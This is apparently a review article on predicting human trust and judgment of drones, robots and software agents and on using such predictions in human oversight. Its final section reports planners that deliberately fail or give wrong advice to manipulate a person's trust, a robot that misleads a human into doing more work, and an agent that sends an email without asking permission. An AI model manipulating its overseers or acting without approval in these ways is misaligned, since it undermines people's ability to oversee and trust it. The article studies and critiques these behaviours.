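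A model that gives unstable answers has a lower ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If the company's model had a reliability of 0.64, its ceiling would be √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, the same as its score. Averaging several of its answers to each route might then be the best way to improve that score.

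The simple formula also assumes that people disagree equally about every route, but they may disagree most about borderline cases, as the researchers who labelled the drone flights did. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) offers an estimate that allows for uneven disagreement and checks it on ratings of speech quality.

In practice, disagreement between raters can put quite a low ceiling on how well a model can predict their ratings. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, predicted how safe people feel on English streets. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street photographs in 70 sessions. Two people who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average on a five-point scale. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.525, and the model's correlation with them was 0.262.

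Parkinson and colleagues give the ceiling as 0.737, though the square root of 0.525 is 0.725. With either figure, the model reaches about 35% of the ceiling, so disagreement between raters doesn't explain most of its poor performance.

More raters would raise the ceiling, to an estimated 0.87 with 20 ratings per photograph. Two equally good models can therefore get different correlations because one study used more raters. The unit should ask how many people rated each route before comparing the company's 0.72 with a competitor's score.

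### The average operator and the individual

A high correlation with average ratings says little about any single operator. Take the four routes that crossed distance with risk, and suppose half the operators judge by distance and half by the overall chance of loss. These ratings are invented:

| Route | Distance judges | Risk judges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, lower risk | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Near, higher risk | 6 | 6 | 6 |
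| Far, lower risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Far, higher risk | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A model that predicts ratings of 4, 6, 2 and 4 for the four routes correlates perfectly with the operators' average ratings. But if operators refuse any route they rate 5 or higher, each one refuses two routes, while the model predicts only one refusal. The model is wrong about every operator on one route in four, and collecting ratings from more operators won't fix this.

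How much worse a model predicts one person's ratings than average ratings depends on how reliable the ratings are. If the average of ten operators' ratings has a reliability of 0.81, a single operator's ratings have a reliability of about 0.30. A perfect model of the average would correlate at √0.30, or about 0.55, with one person's ratings. The company's model, at 80% of the ceiling, would correlate at about 0.44. There are similar gaps in real data. In *SCRIBE*, the reliability was 0.25 to 0.40 for one rater and 0.72 to 0.84 for the average of eight. The street-safety model's correlation fell from 0.262 with average ratings to 0.125 with individual ones.

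Researchers can also directly measure the ceiling on how well one shared prediction could fit everybody. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) predicts each participant's answers from the average of everyone else's, which gives a lower estimate of this ceiling. Including the participant's own answers in the average gives an upper estimate.

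A personal model can exceed this ceiling because some disagreement comes from stable differences between people. To estimate by how much, the unit can have operators rate some routes twice, a few weeks apart. If each person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.80, a personal model could in principle reach a correlation of √0.80, or about 0.89, with their ratings. Knowledge about the individual could therefore add at most the difference between 0.55 and 0.89.

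### Checking each group

A model can work badly for one group even when its overall score is good. Parkinson and colleagues asked participants whether they were a woman or girl. The model's correlation with average ratings was 0.261 for those who said yes and 0.138 for those who said no or preferred not to say. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the test).

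The difference between the groups may also come partly from the number of ratings. The first group gave 2,374 and the second 1,263, so the second group's averages were noisier and its ceiling was lower. Both the ceiling and the correlation should be calculated separately for each group.

The groups also have to be large enough. *Bi3* (2026), a dataset on robots moving among people, includes impressions from 40 participants at one site and 17 at another. A researcher could fit a model at one site and test it at the other, but a test on 17 people would detect only a large failure.

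For a drone unit, the important groups are probably new operators, experienced operators and commanders. The unit should also check the average error for each group, because a model can rank routes in the same order as commanders do while consistently overestimating how dangerous commanders find them.

### Ratings of a robot guide

The best-documented tests involve a robot that guides people through a building. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, had 60 people follow a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot headed efficiently for its destination, spun on the spot or drove the wrong way. The simulation paused regularly so they could rate the robot's competence, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5.

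The researchers trained several models on the eight seconds before each rating, using the movements of the robot and people, a map, and the follower's gaze and facial expression. They also paid online annotators to guess the follower's ratings from the same information. These are the results for competence on 120 examples:

| Predictor | Exactly right | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20% | 1.81 |
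| Human annotator | 42% | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 52% | 0.82 |

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted more accurately than individual annotators, but averaging ten people's guesses would probably have reduced the annotators' error. Annotators who saw only the follower's face did no better than random guessing, so the information came mainly from movement.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues held out one participant at a time. Across the three ratings, the models had an average F1 of 0.25 on the five-point scale and 0.62 when they merged the ratings into two categories. Random guessing also scores higher with two categories, so the increase doesn't mean that the models predicted much better.

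The test also held out only people, not behaviours, because every participant saw the robot do the same three things. A model that only recognised spinning and wrong turns might have scored well. Of the examples where annotators clearly did better than the random forest, 68% involved a mixture of behaviours or an unusual reaction from a person. The model could therefore struggle with an unfamiliar manoeuvre even when the person is not hard to predict.

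Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) later used the same data in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* and reported an F1 of 0.777 for competence, compared with 0.73 for a random forest. Their scores aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who grouped a rating of 3 with the higher ratings, because they counted it as low. They also seem to have chosen their model's settings using all 60 participants and then tested it on the same 60, which would give it a slight advantage.

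Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, tested a more elaborate network that represents people and robots as a graph. With all the training data, its best version scored 0.799 for competence, compared with 0.797 for a plain neural network. With a tenth of the labels, the scores were 0.738 and 0.664. The graph network may be worth using when ratings are scarce, but with plenty of ratings it would improve almost nothing on this measure.

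Diehl and colleagues also tested whether changing the robot's movement changes people's ratings, which accurate predictions alone don't show. They used their model to find better movements for 20 scenes it had predicted people would rate badly. Online viewers' average competence rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 in the ten scenes where the prediction was correct, and from 2.69 to 3.42 in the ten where it was wrong. However, the new movements tended to take the robot straight towards its goal, so a fixed rule of always doing that might have worked equally well and would have been a useful baseline.

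### From simulation to the field

Zhang and colleagues also took their method out of the simulator. They asked passers-by at Yale University to follow a real robot, and 45 people gave 235 sets of ratings. The real robot was a different model from the virtual one but repeated the same three behaviours. These are the F1 scores of random forests on the two-category ratings, always for people left out of the training:

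| Rating | Trained and tested in VR | Trained in VR, tested on the real robot | Trained and tested on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Clear intention | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The VR model lost some accuracy for competence and intention but did almost as well as a model trained on the real robot. With about five ratings per follower, the field scores for competence have a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06, which is too large to tell which training method is better. The researchers compared the field models with each other but not with a constant guess, so a score of 0.56 is hard to interpret.

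A higher benchmark score may not mean better predictions in the field. Parkinson and colleagues developed a second street-safety model that scored 44% higher on a benchmark than their original (0.840 against 0.584). They fixed every design choice before looking at the field ratings. The new model's correlation with those ratings was 0.250, compared with 0.262 for the original. The benchmark contained only 49 images, from another country and a different type of camera, so the improvement was probably specific to those images. Even the field test used photographs, and ratings from people standing in the street might differ.

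The evidence for drones is thinner. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues only predicted that trust would be similar in realistic simulations and real flights. There also seems to be no published test of whether a judgment model based on novices works for experienced drone operators. Wang and colleagues, who worked with test pilots, concluded that listing the factors behind trust helps interpret it but isn't enough for detailed numerical predictions.

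If novices supplied the training data, the unit could compare the model's predictions for 60 new routes with ratings from a small group of experienced operators. The novices' average ratings of those routes are the natural baseline. If these averages correlate poorly with the experienced operators' ratings, a model that reproduces them perfectly will have the same poor correlation.

### Common failures

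Four mistakes can make a poor model look good:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Leaked scenarios | The score drops sharply when the test contains only new routes |
| Ratings bunched at the top of the scale | The model's error is small, but always predicting the average does almost as well |
| Stated trust that doesn't match reliance | The model predicts questionnaire answers but not who takes over |
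| Actual risk mistaken for judgment | The simulator's risk estimate predicts the ratings equally well, and the model fails on routes that look safer or more dangerous than they are |

Dropping data can even out bunched ratings, but it also narrows what the model is tested on. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) reports that drivers' trust averaged 7.97 in a car that worked properly, 7.70 in one that gave false alarms and 5.60 in one that missed hazards. The researchers left the false-alarm condition out of their model because it hadn't lowered trust and they wanted a better balance of high and low ratings. This made the data easier to learn from, but the score doesn't show how well the model works when a car raises false alarms.

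Researchers can avoid the gap between trust and reliance by predicting behaviour directly. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), people watched road footage, supposedly from a self-driving car, and could intervene. The researchers counted a failure to intervene as over-trust if the AI was performing worse than a human. Their model predicted over-trust at the next step with 97.8% accuracy. That would be less impressive if over-trust was very rare or very common, because always making the same guess would then also be highly accurate. The measure also counts someone who was merely distracted as over-trusting.

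Of the four, predicting actual risk is the easiest to mistake for predicting people's judgments, because actual and apparent risk usually agree. Suppose operators pick the more dangerous route in each of 60 pairs, and the closer route is riskier in 50 pairs and safer in the other ten. If operators judge purely by distance, a model that computes only actual risk will still predict 50 of their 60 answers, or 83%.

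Only the other ten pairs can expose it. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) applies the same idea to models of human recognition by comparing them on stimuli where they disagree. The unit should add more pairs on which the company's model and the simulator disagree, and report the score on those pairs separately.

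## Using the predictions in human oversight

An overseer can approve a bad plan or reject good information, and both mistakes have killed people. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on faults in the missile's automated tracking and identification, and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

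If mistakes like these are predictable, a judgment model could identify the cases an overseer is likely to get wrong while there is still time to help.

### Evidence that overseers misjudge

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a robot could change people's minds in a simulated drone-strike task. Participants saw a rapid series of eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. After the robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers programmed the robot to disagree in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of the right answer.

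| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 Americans online |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the first experiment, whether the robot was physically present or projected onto a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often for robots that talked to them during the task (68% to 69% of cases) than for one that only displayed its verdict as text (65%).

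When the robot disagreed with people, it was right less than half the time. If someone is right 72% of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in 72% of those cases. People almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so the loss of accuracy over all 12 rounds was about half as large as it appears in the table, or roughly 9 and 12 percentage points.

This was over-trust, because the advice was random. But participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). Deferring to a partner that seems more capable is reasonable. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can't recognise bad advice without feedback than that they ignore signs of it. The task also tested memory for symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues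 say it bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets.

People's initial confidence helped predict whether they would change their answer when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. A judgment model for overseers could also use their initial confidence.

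Horowitz and Kahn studied a similar decision with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

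When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching depended on how much people knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers suggest this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more recognise its limits.

However, switching is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, where guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice. The survey therefore shows who is easily influenced, but not whether the influence made their decisions worse.

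Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched less often (6.5% compared with 11.6% in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its summary tables). Their reliance also had better resolution, in Lee and See's terms, because they switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the other group switched about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%).

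Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets switched less often, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the other group, so they had less reason to change their answers. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the public's answers would overestimate how often cadets follow advice.

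### Finding the cases to check

To find likely mistakes, the software needs an estimate of each plan's actual risk and a prediction of what the overseer will decide. It flags the plan if the predicted decision is the more dangerous one.

The original two drone routes are such a case, because the far route is predicted to look safer but is slightly riskier. An overseer who always picks it will lose about 96 drones in 1,000 instead of 80.

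An overseer with many plans to review also needs to know which flags matter most. A simple measure is

avoidable loss = chance of choosing the riskier route × difference in risk between the routes

Here it is for three pairs of routes, with invented chances of a wrong choice:

| Pair of routes | Chance of choosing the riskier one | Difference in risk | Avoidable losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
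| The original near and far routes | 90% | 1.6 points | 14 |
| Two near routes, with one and three exposed segments | 30% | 7.5 points | 23 |
| A near route with a 30% chance of loss and a far one with 4% | 2% | 26 points | 5 |

The third pair includes by far the most dangerous route, but the overseer will almost always reject it even without help. The overseer is most likely to get the original pair wrong, but that mistake does little harm. The two near routes deserve attention first, although neither their risk nor their chance of a mistake is the highest in the table.

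These figures are the most that flags could save, because an overseer may ignore them. One reason to ignore flags is that many are false alarms. Suppose an overseer would misjudge 10 out of 100 plans, and the model flags 8 of those and 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 flags, or 31%, are useful. This is still much better than checking 26 plans at random, which would catch two or three mistakes.

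A flag should therefore come with the information that the overseer is likely to miss. For the far route, that might be a note on the map that ten segments with a 1% chance of loss each give a 9.6% chance overall. Alternatively, the software could send the plan to a second overseer, preferably one who makes different mistakes, because two people who both judge by distance will probably agree on the wrong route.

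The judgment model is most useful before an overseer chooses a route, when the software has to select what to display or which of several hundred plans to show a person. Once the overseer has chosen, the software no longer has to predict the choice and can compare it with the estimated risk.

### Prompting an overseer to reconsider

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a system that detects over-trust from people's choices and prompts them to think again. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to check for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves.

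The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time at first. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the inspection's reliability fell to 50%, while people's own accuracy stayed above 80%. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability of the automatic inspection.

The researchers define over-trust with two conditions:

trust in the drone > confidence in oneself

actual human accuracy > actual drone accuracy

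The software can infer that the first condition holds when someone chooses the automatic inspection. To check the second, it needs estimates of both accuracies. The software gave a prompt if both conditions held at the current checkpoint and at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the prompt was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no prompt.

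| Prompt | Manual checks before the storm | Manual checks during the storm | Correct results during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people didn't significantly change how often they checked manually, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the reliability indicator. All four prompted groups did more manual checks during the storm. The written message worked best, and only the group that received it checked significantly more often than the group without prompts. The message group also had a significantly higher d′, the signal-detection measure of ability (0.92 compared with 0.38).

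The differences in the share of correct results were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as expected given how often people checked manually and how accurate each method was. People were right in about 86% of their manual checks during the storm, and the drone in 50% of its inspections. Someone who checks manually 63% of the time should be right about 73% of the time, and someone who checks 22% of the time about 58%. The experiment may have been too small to confirm a real benefit.

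The study also lost 78 of its 194 participants because they didn't reach enough checkpoints in time, mostly after steering the drone off course. The remaining 116 were unevenly divided among the groups, with 29 in the message group and 18 in the triangle group, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

It is harder to tell whether the message made people think again or whether they just obeyed it. Okamura and Yamada could have tested this by sometimes giving the message when the drone was more accurate than the person. If people switched to manual checks just as often in those cases, they would be obeying the message rather than calibrating their trust in the drone. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, a robot's random advice changed many people's minds, so a message from faulty software might do the same.

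The test covered only over-trust. To detect under-trust, the software would look for people who inspect manually when the drone is more accurate. This may not be a mistake, since someone may have good reasons for doing the job personally. Likewise, someone may use a less accurate drone because it is faster. In this experiment, the researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15. They suggest multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor that represents how much that person wants to do the task manually, but they didn't estimate it.

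### When the machine reports its own confidence

The reliability indicator is an example of machine self-confidence, an agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Such an estimate is well calibrated if, for instance, the drone is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Okamura and Yamada cite earlier work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information improved people's trust calibration and the performance of the human–machine team. This suggests that such displays can work, even though the indicator failed in the pothole experiment, but people may need time to learn what the displays imply.

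Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used machine confidence to decide how much to show an overseer. An early version of their display for several search drones gave a detailed explanation whenever a drone changed its behaviour. When several things happened at once, 83% of the students who tried it couldn't understand or check them all. The researchers then limited detailed explanations to cases where a drone's confidence fell below a threshold.

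In a test of the new design, 78 online workers each watched one of five recorded missions, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the missions, a pair of drones reported events at the same time and one was wrong. Among the online workers, 64% understood what both drones were doing when the display gave brief explanations, compared with 48% when it gave detailed ones. Each mission had few viewers, so the difference could be due to chance.

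Experience didn't prevent people from accepting a drone's mistake. In one mission, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, and five of the seven experts believed that a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' errors. The evidence doesn't establish this, because every mission included some explanation and there were none without explanations for comparison.

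The experts did better in another mission, in which a drone had a mechanical failure and its display flashed a request for manual control. Six of the seven noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

The weakness of relying on machine self-confidence is that a drone can be wrong when its confidence is high. In one of the two missions with paired events, a drone reported mist that wasn't there. Its confidence was high, so the display left out the detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake.

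An overseer who checks only the detections below a confidence threshold can miss many errors, even if confident drones are usually right. Suppose drones make 1,000 detections, 900 confident and 100 uncertain. If 2% of the confident detections (18) and 30% of the uncertain ones (30) are wrong, checking only the uncertain ones reduces the overseer's work by 90% but misses 18 of the 48 errors, or 38%.

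A judgment model could help with some of these. Even when the drone reports mist with high confidence, the model might predict that an overseer will believe the report without looking at the video. The software could then show the video frame alongside the report. But without some evidence that the drone might be wrong, such as a conflicting report from a nearby drone, the software would have to show the frame for every report that people tend to believe.

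### Enough trust for the task

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) argues that teams should aim for "satisficing" trust, meaning trust that is good enough for the task. The required level changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

When trust is too low, the team can raise it, for example by explaining the robot's behaviour, or give a person more control so that less trust is needed. If the robot seems unsuited to what comes next, the team can lower trust to a safer level by warning about the robot's limitations. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before the mission on when control should pass between robot and human.

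This fits Wang and colleagues' account of their test pilot, who took over when the trust he needed exceeded the trust he had. Suppose a drone delivers supplies successfully 90% of the time, its overseer puts the figure at 85%, and the next delivery requires a 95% chance of success. The overseer would launch the drone if persuaded that it was 95% reliable, but would then be over-trusting it. If a human pilot can raise the chance of success to 95% by flying the final approach, the delivery can go ahead without anyone overestimating the drone.

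The trust sufficient for cooperation may be more than the agent's performance justifies. In that case, a team should raise an overseer's trust only to the justified level and make up the difference by changing the task or the division of work.

The approach also requires a way to estimate trust during a mission. Webb and Hunt propose combining signs such as manual overrides, closer monitoring and how near people stay to a robot. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, each working with two robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This measure is only a small part of the framework, which is still an untested proposal.

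### Approving what software agents do

Software agents can send emails, edit files and run commands, and their users often have to approve or refuse these actions. In Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. They rated each from 1 to 5 for how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

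| Task | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the assignment check to have the highest stakes, but students most wanted to approve the email before the agent sent it. This is probably because an email reaches another person and can't be taken back, whereas students could check the agent's choice of file before submitting it. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One of them had told it to send the email but still expected a chance to review the text.

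Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning users accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had not acted without permission. The email also got the lowest success rating, 3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the other tasks, so some of the lower trust may reflect a worse result. A study would separate these explanations if it varied whether an action is reversible and whether other people can see it, while keeping the quality the same.

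The ratings suggest that a single trust score would be a poor guide to when a software agent should ask permission. With a model that predicts a judgment for each type of action, the agent could search files freely but still have to show every email before sending it.

Users' wishes don't measure risk, because users can only ask to approve actions they expect. For example, eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file to their folder. A permission system based only on what users say they want would miss harmful actions that never occurred to them.

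Asking about every action is not a good solution either, because a user who approves every request will also approve the few harmful ones. The system could instead rank requests by how likely the user is to approve them wrongly and how much damage that would do, as with the drone routes. An action that looks routine but would delete the only copy of a file, for example, would rank high.

Pochampally and colleagues measured how much students wanted to approve actions, not how carefully they would have read the requests. Someone who insists on seeing every email may still approve the tenth without reading it.

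### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

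The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a military drone in contested space. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it doesn't cover unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones.

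Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation.

None of these texts sets a minimum score for an overseer's judgment. A drone unit could comply by giving its overseers a stop button and a training course, and still not know which flights they will wrongly approve. It could find out by testing them on flights whose risk is known.

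### When the risk estimate is wrong

The method's main limit is that it needs a better estimate of actual risk than the overseer's. Otherwise, it will change decisions that were right.

Suppose an overseer chooses the safer of two routes with probability *a*, the software does so with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the software is right is

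*b*(1 − *a*)/[*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

For an overseer who is right 72% of the time, this gives:

| How often the software is right overall | How often it is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |

The 50% row matches the random robot in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment. Even software that is right 90% of the time will be wrong in more than a fifth of the disagreements, so a prompt should give its reasons and let the overseer refuse.

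For the original pair of routes, even a small error in the estimated risk could cause a prompt to increase losses. If the near route's chance of loss is really 10%, a prompt that persuades the overseer to switch to it will raise the expected losses from about 96 drones in 1,000 to 100.

Okamura and Yamada avoided this problem because they controlled the weather and the reliability of the drone's inspections. For real use, they suggest calculating the agent's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and estimating the person's accuracy from practice sessions. That could work for potholes, where someone can later check the road, but it is much harder for a new route past an opponent who may have since moved.

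The software also has to be more accurate than the overseer in the cases where they disagree. A simulator may be more accurate than an operator on most routes but lack data on the jamming that brought down a drone in one valley last week. If the operator refuses to fly there, the software will classify the refusal as a mistake. Asking operators for their reasons would let analysts add the jamming to the simulator.

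If the overseer and the software rely on the same false information, the error won't produce a disagreement to flag. For example, if a missile launcher is missing from both the operator's map and the simulator, the operator will judge the route safe and the simulator will rate it safe too. A more accurate judgment model won't help, because it will correctly predict that the operator will approve the flight.

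## Agents that plan around human trust

An agent can also use a judgment model itself to choose actions based on how a person is likely to react. If a drone's software predicts that the overseer will refuse a plan, it could explain the plan, pick another route or try to change how much the overseer trusts the drone, depending on what the designers reward.

### Trust as a hidden state

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object by hand. The team scores these points:

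| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects remain but not how much the person trusts it, so it assigns a probability to each level of trust from 1 to 7. It revises these probabilities each time the person intervenes or chooses not to.

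The planner also needs two models of the person, which Chen and colleagues fitted to data from 222 online participants. The first predicts how trust changes after each outcome, as Beta updating does in Guo and Yang's model. Successes raised trust, failures lowered it (most when it had been high), and interventions left it unchanged or slightly lower.

The second model predicts whether the person will let the robot continue:

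chance of letting it continue = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*))

*v* = *b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure

Here *b* is the probability the person assigns to the robot succeeding with that object, which depends on trust. If *b* is 0.6 for the glass, *v* is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and the person lets the robot continue only 14% of the time. If *b* rises to 0.9, the person lets it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise in *b* increases the rate only from 65% to 71%, so trust has much less effect on the person's decision.

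The planner uses these models to search for the policy (a rule for choosing the next action) with the highest expected score over the whole task. An action can be worth taking for its points, for what the person's reaction reveals about their trust, or for its effect on their later decisions. When the robot never fails, the best policy moves the bottles first and attempts the glass once trust is high enough. A planner that ignored trust tried to move the glass first because it was worth the most.

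Chen and colleagues tested both planners on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. With the trust-aware planner, online participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In person, nobody stepped in for the can, and participants stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Team scores were significantly higher with the trust-aware planner in both experiments.

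Average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners, so the benefit seems to have come from trying to move the glass at a better time. A fixed rule of moving the cheapest objects first might have worked about as well, but the experiments didn't test one. The evidence for the trust model is also modest, because the model fitted the original data only slightly better than one without trust (a total log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4) and had at least three more parameters.

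### Why more trust isn't always better

In those experiments the robot always succeeded, so people had no reason to stop it. Chen and colleagues then computed what the planner would do if the robot failed with the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot take the glass is worth −7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the team does better if the person steps in.

They also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. Under the best policy, the robot now reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person lets it continue, the planner estimates that trust is high, and the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will step in for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the person will step in for the glass by more than 0.9/7.8, or about 12 percentage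 points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to exceed 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. It should score higher, because the planner chose it for its score and the simulation used the planner's own model of people. The result does show that maximising trust can conflict with maximising the score, but the size of the gap depends on the assumed 90% failure rate. Chen and colleagues didn't test the deliberate failures on people.

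Failing on purpose is also a poor way to give a warning. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm can't speak, but a written warning that it drops nine glasses out of ten would protect the glass just as well, without leading anyone to believe that the arm can't lift a bottle.

### When the robot has its own goal

Chen and colleagues' robot shared one score with its partner. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider a robot with a separate goal. In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Each wants more plates on the table but would rather the other carried them.

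If the robot carries two plates in each round, it earns 2.4 points and the person earns 4. If it carries one plate and then stops, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot then earns 2.8 points and the person 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. The robot was not programmed to mislead, but it does so because it maximises its own score using a model of how people interpret its actions. A more suspicious person, who had good reason to think that the robot could carry plates easily, would not be misled.

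Losey and Sadigh also asked ten people to balance a simulated pole with a robot's help. With one strategy, the robot sometimes tipped the pole to make the person take over. People then did more of the work, and the pole stayed up less of the time. They agreed less that this robot's goal was to keep the pole upright (3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped), though they felt they understood both robots about equally well. Keeping the pole upright was one of the robot's goals, but the researchers also rewarded it for getting people involved, so participants were partly right to think that its goals differed from theirs.

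A planner can also learn to mislead because its model of people is wrong. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear protective gear. When the planner assumed that distrustful people ignore advice, misleading them had no benefit. When it assumed that they do the opposite of what it advises, it gave wrong advice at low trust, because this would steer them as easily as correct advice steers people who obey.

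Adding a reward for gaining trust mostly stopped this. Its effect on the mission depended on how people really behave. These are the average scores for an accurate robot whose partner starts with a trust of 0.33:

| What the planner assumes and rewards | People really do the opposite | People really ignore the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the opposite, mission only | −768 | −809 |
| Assumes the opposite, mission and trust | −833 | −763 |
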